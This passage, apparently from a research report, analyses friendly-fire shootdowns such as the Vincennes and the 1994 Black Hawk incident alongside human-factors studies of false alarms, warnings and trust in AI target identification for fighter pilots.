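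A crew has more people to notice a mistake, but they can also spread it. Three others aboard the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, though it is not clear that they reached this conclusion independently. A lone pilot avoids this kind of error by reading the altitude directly, but has nobody in the cockpit to suggest that the target might be an airliner. An AI that proposes a shot could also put the pilot in much the same position as Captain Rogers, who received a summary from an adviser he trusted while he was busy with another fight. Rogers's adviser was a person, so the case is evidence about relying on summaries more than about relying on machines.

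Ships and fighters also have different sensors. A ship has a large radar and can follow an aircraft from take-off. A fighter moves fast and has a smaller radar that covers only part of the sky, so it may have a shorter and less certain track on which to base a label. But a pilot can sometimes change course to see how the other aircraft responds, or fly close enough to look at it, though if it is 40 miles away this means flying into the range of an enemy's missiles. Fogarty noted that the Vincennes could not identify Flight 655 by sight because there was no fighter patrol to send.

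The third Patriot incident is the most relevant to pilots' decisions because a pilot mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one and fired at it. The public summary does not describe what the aircraft's own systems displayed, and without that information the error cannot be attributed to automation bias.

Older air defence systems classify tracks by rules that people wrote. One rule on the Vincennes applied the label "assumed enemy" to certain high-flying tracks with speeds between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. A crew member who knew this rule could work out that an airliner would never trigger it. A machine-learning classifier has no such rule to read, so although it may make fewer mistakes overall, its users will find it harder to predict which types of aircraft it will confuse. Written rules are also easier to correct. The British inquiry could recommend narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles,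 whereas engineers who find a similar fault in a learned model have to retrain it and then test whether they have introduced another. However, readable rules help mostly before and after a battle, and they did not prevent the loss of the Tornado, when the crew had only a minute to act.

A more basic problem with using these cases to estimate how often pilots will trust an AI too much is that people investigate them because they ended badly. The Patriot force whose crews fired at two friendly aircraft also engaged nine ballistic missiles under the same doctrine, and none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths. Crews with less trust in the system might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through. A collection of shootdowns also leaves out crews who held fire when they should not have. In 1987, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark, whose crew did not shoot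 back, and 37 of them died. Fogarty listed that attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire from the Vincennes the following year.

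## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and identification by expectation

On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two US Air Force F-15s flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather. The pilots mistook them for Russian-built Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), reviews the Air Force's investigation. Unlike the crews of the Patriot batteries and the USS Gettysburg, these pilots saw their targets directly, and no machine had labelled the helicopters hostile. The case is therefore evidence that expectation can badly mislead a pilot even without an AI.

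### What a second look is worth

Expectation affects how a pilot interprets an ambiguous shape and how long they look at it. Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, describe the F-15 pilots' belief that no friendly aircraft were in the area as a schema, a general picture of the world that guides what people look for and how they interpret what they see. The flight schedule, the briefing, the controllers' answers, the missing IFF replies and the visual passes each seemed to confirm this belief. Rafferty and colleagues inferred this from accounts of the incident. Nobody measured what the pilots perceived, so the reconstruction is plausible but not an experimental finding.

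A pilot can reasonably use expectation to interpret a poor view, since a blurred helicopter deep inside Iraq is more likely to be Iraqi than the same blur over Texas. But he should not count the expectation twice. The lead pilot told GAO that he assumed the Hinds were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. If their location had also helped him identify the helicopters as Hinds, the sighting was hardly separate evidence that they were Iraqi.

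Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot thinks a helicopter is 80% likely to be a Hind and otherwise a Black Hawk with extra fuel tanks. On a fast pass, the pilot would report "Hind" 95% of the time if it is a Hind and 80% of the time if it is a Black Hawk. The report is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a Hind as for a Black Hawk (0.95 / 0.80), so it raises the probability of a Hind from 80% to 83%. A second fast pass would raise it to 85% at most, and probably less, because whatever misled the pilot the first time would still be there.

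Now suppose that a pilot making a slow, close pass would mistake a Black Hawk for a Hind only 5 times in 100. A report of "Hind" would then raise the probability that the helicopter was a Hind to almost 99%. More importantly, the slow pass would be a better check on the first identification, because it would expose the error 95 times in 100 if the helicopter were a Black Hawk, compared with 20 in 100 for the fast pass.

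### The briefing

The helicopters and fighters were supporting Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone in northern Iraq. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with controllers on board, directed air traffic. The rules barred other aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it, and the two F-15s were to search it that day.

The day's tasking order listed Black Hawks, but with "as required" instead of a flight time. Commanders had also exempted the helicopters from waiting for the search because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exception. The head of an F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopters' schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to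 meet them. F-15 pilots did not fly such missions and did not get the schedule. A single line about the helicopters' plans in the briefing could have made the F-15 pilots consider that a slow, low contact might be friendly.

The Black Hawks entered the zone at 9:21, stopped at Zakhu and then set off for Irbil, much deeper inside. The table gives approximate times for what followed, calculated from the intervals in the two reports and the shootdown time of 10:30 in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*, a user-submitted record.

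| Time | F-15 pilots | AWACS | What could have disconfirmed "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | Enter the zone | Does not mention the helicopters | A report that two Black Hawks were in the zone |
| 10:22 | Find a slow contact and check its IFF | Reports no radar contact there | Following up a brief friendly reply |
| 10:23–10:28 | Report the contact again | Receives friendly IFF replies, but reports only a radar contact | The word "friendly" |
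| 10:28–10:30 | Make one visual pass each | Can no longer separate the aircraft on its screens | A slower pass, or a clear "I can't identify them" |
| 10:30 | Check IFF once more and fire | Does not intervene | A request for permission to fire |

### The IFF checks

The lead pilot had briefed that the fighters would use IFF Modes I and IV. Mode I is a general signal with 32 possible codes. That day, the code was 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the zone, but the helicopters were still sending 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had corrected them.

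The president of the accident board concluded that the wrong code had prevented a Mode I reply from appearing in the F-15s. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis. With the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his display should have shown any reply in Mode I or Mode II, whatever the code. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode II code, which identifies an individual aircraft. The AWACS was receiving both modes while the F-15s reported nothing. Tests on the lead F-15 found no fault that would explain this. The crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder and damaged the other too badly to tell whether it had worked fully. The reason for the missing replies is still unknown.

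Mode IV is encrypted and gives the most reliable identification of a friend. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first Mode IV check had been positive. Nine days later, he told the board that the positive reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. The rest of that check, another four or five seconds, was negative.

An encrypted reply is hard to fake and a missing one proves little, so the one second of "friend" should have counted for more than the missing replies that followed. It may have been a glitch, but it was a good reason to ask the AWACS directly whether any friendly helicopters were nearby. Instead, in almost the reverse of automation bias, the lead pilot discounted the one correct reply and accepted the missing ones, which agreed with what he already believed.

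### The AWACS crew's silence

Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994) reported from the Pentagon's investigation that some controllers knew the helicopters were American but did not tell the colleagues overseeing the F-15s. One controller handled traffic heading to the zone, and another handled traffic inside it. By custom, the first kept handling the helicopters after they entered, because they usually stayed near the border. When the Black Hawk pilots gave their destination in code, this controller did not know which town the code meant and did not look it up.

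Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals, and their symbol stayed on the AWACS screens without a track. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The crew assumed that the helicopters had landed and removed the symbol, so the screens no longer showed any sign of them.

It was the controllers' first day working together. According to Stars and Stripes (1994), the mission crew commander had flown only one mission in the previous three months. Two experienced people were on board to help the new crew, but one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and sleep.

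When the lead pilot first reported his contact, the AWACS crew replied that they had nothing there. When he reported it again, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not identify it. Neither answer was evidence that the contact was hostile, but both would have sounded like confirmation to pilots who expected the AWACS crew to warn them about friendly aircraft. This is relying on the absence of a warning, as people do with automated warning systems, except that here the warning was expected from a human crew.

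The Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS, had the authority to stop an engagement. The pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to him but did not. He knew about the intercept but was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap, and he testified that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

### The visual passes and the shots

The lead pilot stayed high for as long as he could because he was worried about ground fire, terrain and other aircraft. He then descended and looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. These Black Hawks had wing-mounted fuel tanks, roughly where a Hind carries weapons. None of the Black Hawk pictures he had trained with showed the tanks, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground. He compared what he had seen with silhouettes in a book and decided that the helicopters were Hinds.

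He later told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag, that the helicopters were not acting in a hostile way, and that they could have been Syrian or Iranian. Leveson and colleagues add that American allies in the area also flew Hinds. As with the Su-27, even correctly identifying the type would not have shown whose side the helicopters were on. The accident board thought the pilots probably could not have seen the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they flew.

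The lead pilot called out the identification and asked his wingman to confirm it. The wingman looked from further away, for two or three seconds, and answered "Tally two". The board concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably take this as confirmation, but the wingman maintained that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before hearing this reply. Either way, nobody had made a second identification, and the wingman told GAO that they should have taken another pass.

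The lead pilot made a final Mode I check, repeating one that had already failed, and fired one missile at the trailing helicopter. The wingman destroyed the other. The pilots' own testimony is the main evidence of what they saw, because the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his display recorder. Both men later faced possible criminal charges.

The fighter pilots had plenty of time. The operation's mission director said that they could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before the helicopters left the zone. The pilot in the 40-mile case has only 45 seconds, so the shootdown is poor evidence about time pressure. It does show that extra time does not help a pilot who sees no reason to use it.

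### Pilot error, drift or failed control

An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes behind the shootdown. Explanations differ mostly in which of these mistakes they treat as important.

Senior officers in the operation emphasised the pilots' lack of discipline. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored repeated instructions from the command officer on the AWACS to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. The task force commander also suspected rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only fighter victory. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. He told GAO that involving the chain of command would have slowed things down, and the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance at a victory.

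This explains best why the pilots fired so quickly when nothing required it, although others have only guessed at the motive. It does not explain why the AWACS crew failed to warn them or why nobody had given them the helicopters' schedule. A more disciplined pilot would still have started with the same false belief, but would probably have asked the question that would have corrected it.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, proposed a different explanation in his book *Friendly Fire*, which he called "practical drift": everyday practice gradually moves away from written rules because the shortcuts work. Helicopter crews kept using the identification code for Turkey, and controllers left the helicopters with the wrong desk. These habits did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the border. When the helicopters flew deep into the zone, the F-15 pilots relied on the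 written rule that nobody would be there before them, while the helicopter crews relied on the exception to it.

Drift explains how people in each unit could believe they were acting correctly, and why the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident. It is less useful for explaining the haste, which Snook attributes partly to the rare chance of combat in peacetime and to defensive responses that fighter pilots practise until they are automatic.

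Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, asks what should have prevented the shootdown at each level of the organisation, and why it did not. Some of the failures that Leveson and colleagues found came from inadequate written rules rather than from drift away from them. The F-15s used anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked. An order required F-15 pilots to switch to ordinary radio mode to talk to certain other aircraft, but it did not list Black Hawks, so the F-15 and helicopter pilots could not have spoken to each other even on the same frequency.

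Their analysis also explains why no senior commander noticed the problem. The task force commander often flew on the helicopters, and the AWACS seemed to be following those flights. He also flew F-16s, and because the F-16 squadron's briefings included the helicopter schedules, he assumed that every squadron had them. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, but the helicopters got compatible radios only after the shootdown.

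Leveson and colleagues also dispute one detail of Snook's account. He blamed poor communication between the two controllers on a broken computer terminal, which kept them from sitting side by side as they normally would. But the custom was to keep the helicopters on the first desk even when the two sat together.

The control analysis does not show how much each failure mattered, and an investigator who looks for flaws at every level after an accident will usually find them. The three explanations are still compatible, and Leveson's is the most useful for designing a cockpit adviser because it identifies where the missing information was and what kept it from the pilots. A full account of the last two minutes must also include the pilots' own decisions.

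The military's first remedies, which began the next day, mostly gave pilots better evidence. The tasking order now included helicopter flight times, crews had to confirm a working Mode IV before entering the zone, and the Black Hawks got new radios and white stripes on their rotor blades. Commanders also tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command described "an apparent friendly fire incident". It attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to the translated statement in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that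 early official statements did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air.

The Wall Street Journal went further than the official account, citing three people familiar with the investigation's initial findings who said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify this. According to Antena 3's summary of the Journal's report, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. Both accounts may be right, since a country's air defences can include its fighters. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses, but that does not establish who fired.

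None of these accounts includes an official finding on why the misidentification happened. They do not establish whether the F-15Es answered IFF, whether the Kuwaiti pilot saw them, or whether the "hostile" declaration came from the pilot, a controller or a computer. Infostart's *Iráni háború* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti fighters were in the air to stop Iranian drones, which makes expectation an obvious possible cause. But a Black Hawk with fuel tanks resembles a Hind much more than an F-15E resembles a drone in appearance or flight.

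If one pilot fired all three missiles, a single mistake may have caused all three losses. A pilot who has accepted that a group is hostile has little reason to identify its second and third members separately.

### What an AI identification would have changed

The F-15s of 1994 had no AI adviser, so the effect of one can only be inferred from what the pilots lacked. They did not have the replies that the AWACS was receiving. A system that compared those replies with the Mode II codes in the tasking order could have labelled the contact "friendly helicopter" several minutes before the shots. A data link and a simple matching rule might have been enough to do this without AI.

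An AI limited to the F-15's own sensors and schedule could have made things worse. Its inputs would have been a slow contact deep inside Iraq, no Mode I reply, no lasting Mode IV reply and no friendly flight expected at that time. It might well have labelled the contact "hostile, 0.90". The pilots could easily have taken that label for a second opinion, even though it would have rested on the same missing replies as their own reasoning.

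A camera with a recognition model would have added separate evidence, because it does not depend on IFF, and it might have recognised a Black Hawk from further away than the pilots could. But if engineers had trained the model on the same kind of photographs as the pilots, taken from the ground and showing the helicopter without the fuel tanks, it could have made the same mistake, so its evidence would have been only partly independent of theirs.

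Even a correct "friendly" label on a screen might not have saved the helicopters, because the lead pilot might have dismissed it. He had already dismissed a friendly Mode IV reply as an anomaly, and F-15 pilots had ignored a human officer the week before. It would be more dependable to require pilots to halt an attack after any friendly indication until someone has explained it, because this rule would not rely on their opinion of the system. Over northern Iraq, the rule would have delayed the attack by a few minutes, and the pilots had time to wait. At 40 miles from a possible enemy with missiles, the delay could get a pilot killed, particularly if the enemy learned to trigger false friendly indications.

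## False alarms and the loss of response to warnings

The lead F-15 pilot over Iraq dismissed a correct friendly reply as an anomaly. Pilots can also dismiss correct threat warnings, especially if most earlier warnings were false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and even an accurate detector can cause it if real threats are rare.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that 1 track in 100 is hostile, and that an AI flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others. Over 10,000 tracks:

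- 100 tracks are hostile, of which the AI flags 95 and misses 5.
- 9,900 tracks are not hostile, of which the AI flags 495.

The pilot gets 590 alerts, and only 95 of them, or about 16%, are true. In general, if b is the share of tracks that are hostile, h the share of hostile tracks that the AI flags, and f the share of other tracks that it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

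The AI is much more reliable when it leaves a track unflagged than when it issues an alert. Of the 9,410 tracks it leaves unflagged, only 5 are hostile, so it is correct on 99.95% of them.

The share of alerts that are true depends on the share of tracks that are hostile, even if the software stays the same. If half of all tracks were hostile, as might happen in a large attack, 95% of the same AI's alerts would be true. A pilot who had learned on quiet patrols that five alerts in six are false would be in the habit of doubting them, which would be dangerous on the first day of a war.

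Even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*.

### Moving the alert threshold

A detector raises an alert when its score for a track passes a threshold set by its designers. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold for the AI above. In the table, the scores of hostile tracks and of other tracks follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a common assumption in signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise.

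| Hostile tracks flagged, of 100 | Hostile tracks missed | False alerts, of 9,900 other tracks | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | about 1,660 | 6% |
| 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 80 | 20 | about 70 | 53% |
| 50 | 50 | about 5 | 91% |

Raising the number of hostile tracks caught from 80 to 95 adds about 28 false alerts for each extra track caught, and raising it from 95 to 99 adds about 290. Only a better detector or a second source of evidence can reduce both missed hostile tracks and false alerts at once.

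Designers usually set the alert threshold low because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and gives it as one reason people stop using alarm systems. A low threshold can still be sensible, because a pilot who gets an alert may only have to look at something. The threshold can therefore be well below the 0.90 that justified firing in the earlier example. But designers also have to account for how false alerts affect the pilot's response to true ones.

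### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alarm can influence people both when it sounds and when it does not. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance is responding to an alert, and a pilot who turns to examine a flagged track is complying. Reliance is not taking precautions while the system is silent, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. An example is a pilot leaving the radar page closed because nothing has been flagged.

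In theory, compliance with alerts should depend only on how often alerts are true, and reliance on silence only on how often there is no threat when the AI is silent. A rational pilot using the AI described above would be sceptical of its alerts but would hardly ever search for threats it had not flagged.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the reading left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

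| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were true | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Average response time to a failure with a true alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once when the aid sounded. But they checked the gauge more while it was silent, and their tracking suffered. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded to true alerts so slowly that they did worse than students with no aid. They usually agreed with the true alerts eventually, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones.

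False alarms also harmed tracking before any alert had sounded, although this aid's silence was always correct. Tracking error averaged 243 with false alarms, 182 with misses, and at most 131 with a perfect aid or no aid. The difference between false alarms and misses was not significant. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence, while misses damage only reliance on silence.

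Another explanation is that students looked at the gauge early because they expected to need it soon. The aid with false alarms sounded in 90% of trials, usually within a few seconds, so they had good reason to look early even if they did not distrust its silence. Dixon and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that false alarms may be easier to notice than misses.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed some of these differences in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3, which was present in half of them. Before each picture, a red cue indicated that the digit was present or a green cue that it was absent, and afterwards the students learned whether they had been right. In two of the four groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time, but red cues were correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Of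 these two groups, only the 95% group relied on the green cues. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the green cues varied instead, and this made no significant difference to how students responded to the red ones.

The two effects are therefore distinguishable but not independent, at least in these experiments. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, note that other studies did find them separate. If fighter pilots behave like these students, an AI that often labels harmless tracks "hostile" could lead them to doubt its correct "neutral" labels too, and to spend attention checking those labels.

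More false alarms can be worth accepting if they come with fewer misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a joystick tracking task while a traffic display warned of aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the basic alert gave 10 false alarms and had 10 misses among 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 new pilots, it gave 16 false alarms and had 4 misses. The second group tracked better and detected conflicts much more accurately, though they responded about a second later in some conditions.

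Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. They also warned against extending the result to systems with much lower thresholds. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true, so that experiment is weak evidence about an AI whose alerts are true 16% of the time.

### Probability matching

People who cannot check an alarm often respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true, a behaviour called probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested participants with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants showed probability matching, while about 10% responded to all alarms or none.

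Matching is a poor strategy if the person cannot tell which alarms are true, just as following 85 recommendations in 100 at random was worse than following them all. A pilot who responded at random to 16% of the 590 alerts would deal with about 15 of the 95 flagged hostile tracks and still waste time on about 80 false alerts. If ignoring a real threat is more than about 5.2 times (495 / 95) as harmful as a needless response, it is better to respond to every alert. Below that ratio, it is better to ignore them all. Matching is never the best choice on average, although it may feel like a reasonable compromise.

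Manzey and colleagues found that people's responses to alarms were often all-or-nothing. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether its alarms were true. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the student's group. Students responded to nearly all alarms when at least 70% were true. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all.

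Ignoring alarms was sensible in this experiment because the same number of points was at stake for each kind of mistake, and students with mostly false alarms did better on their other task. For combat pilots, the consequences of different mistakes are much more unequal, so the students' willingness to ignore alarms is not a reliable estimate of how willing pilots would be.

In the second experiment, letting students check whether an alarm was true sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect. The benefit depended on how much other work the students had, but not on how much effort a check took. A pilot might therefore check a doubtful alert when dealing with one unidentified track, but ignore it when also defending against a second aircraft.

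### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data for 497 alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close together, at five American facilities. About 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft losing their required separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

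A count of ignored alerts can be misleading. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a US Federal Aviation Administration study, examined 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in centres that handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% in facilities nearer airports. None of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond to a conflict, they responded before the alert.

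Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's rules but of no use to the controller. This category is broader than false alerts and includes warnings about a problem the controller has already solved. The team still feared that so many nuisance alerts would make controllers less responsive to real ones. The concern is reasonable, but no errors followed the unanswered alerts, so this evidence gives it little support.

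The 2009 study cannot rule out a modest cry-wolf effect either. It compared false-alert rates across only five facilities, and some controllers face rates far higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system over 11 months to be false.

Controllers can also watch both aircraft on radar throughout, so an alert usually adds to what they already know. This resembles the condition in which Manzey's students could check the alarms. It is less like the situation of a fighter pilot, who may first learn of a track from the alert.

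*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. The alarms often gave little guidance on what to do, and they interrupted staff who were busy with other patients.

In medicine, *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* studied about 3,000 patients whose doctors looked for growths in the bowel, some with the help of modern AI that marked suspicious spots on the video. Both systems detected every growth when tested alone, but only the one with fewer false positives significantly improved the doctors' detection rate. False alarms probably explain the difference, though the systems may have differed in other ways. The result suggests that a detector's accuracy in the laboratory is a poor guide to how much it will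 help an expert.

### Which false alarms people forgive

People probably tolerate a false alarm better if they can see why it happened. For example, a controller who knows that one of two converging aircraft is about to turn away can quickly dismiss the alert. The alert also indicates that the system is following the right aircraft. This may explain how controllers can get so many nuisance alerts without ignoring the useful ones.

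Obvious mistakes are likely to damage trust more. Wickens and Colcombe cite research by Madhavan and colleagues which found that people lose trust in automation when it fails at tasks they find easy. A pilot might still trust an AI after it mistakes a fast, silent aircraft from enemy territory for an enemy, but not after it makes the same mistake about an airliner on its usual route with its transponder on.

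This tolerance for understandable false alarms has a drawback for designers. A machine-learning classifier can make mistakes that look absurd to a person and still perform better than that person overall, so a pilot who judged it by its strangest error would trust it too little. Understandable false alarms can still be harmful, and an AI that shares the pilot's expectations may make mistakes that the pilot finds entirely reasonable.

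### Warnings in combat aircraft

Fighters already carry systems that warn of radars and missiles. A radar warning receiver picks up radar signals and compares their frequency, pulse pattern and other features with a stored library. It displays the radar's probable type and direction, and often sounds an alert if the radar appears to be tracking the aircraft or guiding a missile.

Such an alert can correctly report a radar that poses no danger to the aircraft. Both sides may use the same type of radar, two types may have similar signals, or the beam may be following another aircraft nearby. The radar may also belong to friendly forces, as it did when an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery in 2003. That pilot acted on a threat that did not exist, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf error.

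Friendly radars can also make warnings routine, as they may have done for the Black Hawk pilots who complained about fighters' radar locks. If most of a crew's radar warnings come from friendly forces, they have little reason to take evasive action when a friendly unit is about to fire on them.

Gaps in the library can also cause misses, which may be why the F-35 failed to identify the SA-20. A pilot who knows about such gaps should rely less on the absence of a warning, especially early in a war.

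Many missile warning systems use infrared or ultraviolet sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a rocket motor, so they have less to detect once the motor burns out. Fires, flares, reflected sunlight or someone else's rocket can resemble that exhaust, and real missiles are very rare compared with bright objects on the ground. As an invented example, suppose a squadron flies 1,000 hours with one false missile warning every five hours. During that time, an enemy fires two missiles at the squadron, and the system detects both. Only 2 of the 202 warnings, or about 1%, are true.

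The crews should still respond to every warning if being hit is more than 100 times as harmful as a needless response (200 / 2). This is normally the case when the response is to release a few flares and turn. It may not be when the aircraft is running out of flares, or when a turn would take it towards another threat. An enemy who can easily trigger false warnings could make pilots use up their flares before the real attack.

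None of the experiments described above used radar or missile warnings, so they cannot show how often fighter pilots ignore such warnings. Wickens and Colcombe's traffic display experiment is the closest, but its student pilots were avoiding collisions on a desktop screen and saw a new aircraft every ten seconds. An AI that flags hostile tracks also requires a more complicated response than a missile warning, because the pilot has to investigate and may have to change course. This makes each false alert more disruptive and the pilot more tempted to ignore the next one.

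### Graded alerts

A graded alert has more than two states so that it can show how likely a threat is. An AI might mark one track "probable threat" with a sound and a red symbol, and another "possible threat" with only an amber symbol.

The table of thresholds shows how grading alerts could help. Suppose the AI gives a strong alert for scores above the threshold that catches 80 of the 100 hostile tracks, and a weak alert for scores between that threshold and the lower one that catches 95. The pilot would get about 150 strong alerts, 53% of them true, and about 440 weak ones, of which only 15 (3%) would be true. Without grading, all 590 look the same and 16% are true. Grading adds no evidence from the sensors, but it lets the pilot see which alerts to check first. However, the pilot may learn to ignore the weak alerts, which would leave those 15 hostile tracks effectively unflagged.

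Experiments have not consistently found a benefit from graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots used them in half of their sessions, with a middle level for traffic that was hard to judge, just inside or outside the 3-mile limit. The researchers expected pilots to switch attention quickly only when an alert was serious, but graded alerts did not improve performance overall. They made tracking worse in the first experiment, and in the second they made conflict detection less accurate when the joystick task was difficult.

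In a dissertation on such alerts, Colcombe likewise found that grading did not make up for the harm caused by a lower threshold. But Wickens and Colcombe cite an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alerts helped people with the alerted task when the other task was hard, and one by St. John and Manes in which graded alerts made visual search more accurate. A middle level may help or burden people depending on whether they have time to think about it.

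Grading alerts by likelihood differs from grading them by urgency, which Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend for air traffic control. They propose making an alert more conspicuous as a conflict gets closer. In air combat, the two methods can rank aircraft differently. An aircraft 60 miles away may be almost certainly hostile, while an unidentified one at 15 miles is probably neutral but far more urgent to check. If a single colour scale showed both, the pilot would not know whether red meant likely hostile or urgent.

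In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, graded alerts produced the worst results when they used only colour. Spoken alerts generally helped pilots detect conflicts, but in the experiment with more false alarms they also seemed to distract pilots from the joystick task. Using sound only for strong alerts might reduce this distraction, but it would leave weak alerts to colour alone.

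## Under-trust and the rejection of correct advice

Under-trust means trusting a system less than its performance warrants. It can lead to disuse, which is rejecting or switching off automation that would have helped. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. A pilot who ignores a type of alert that is true 3 times in 100 may be making good use of limited time rather than under-trusting the system.

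A pilot can show algorithm aversion without under-trusting the AI. Suppose an AI identifies 85 tracks in 100 correctly and a pilot working alone identifies 75. The pilot knows the AI's record but believes their own is 90 in 100, so they keep their own answer whenever the two disagree. They get 75 tracks right instead of the 85 they would have got by following the AI. A briefing on the AI's accuracy would not help, because the pilot already trusts the AI the right amount and is mistaken about their own skill.

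Most writing on military AI is about the danger of over-trust. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will approve whatever targets a machine recommends. In his view, they overlook evidence that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Several recent experiments with military participants are relevant to this disagreement, although most measure something slightly different from the rejection of correct advice.

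### Cadets identifying aircraft

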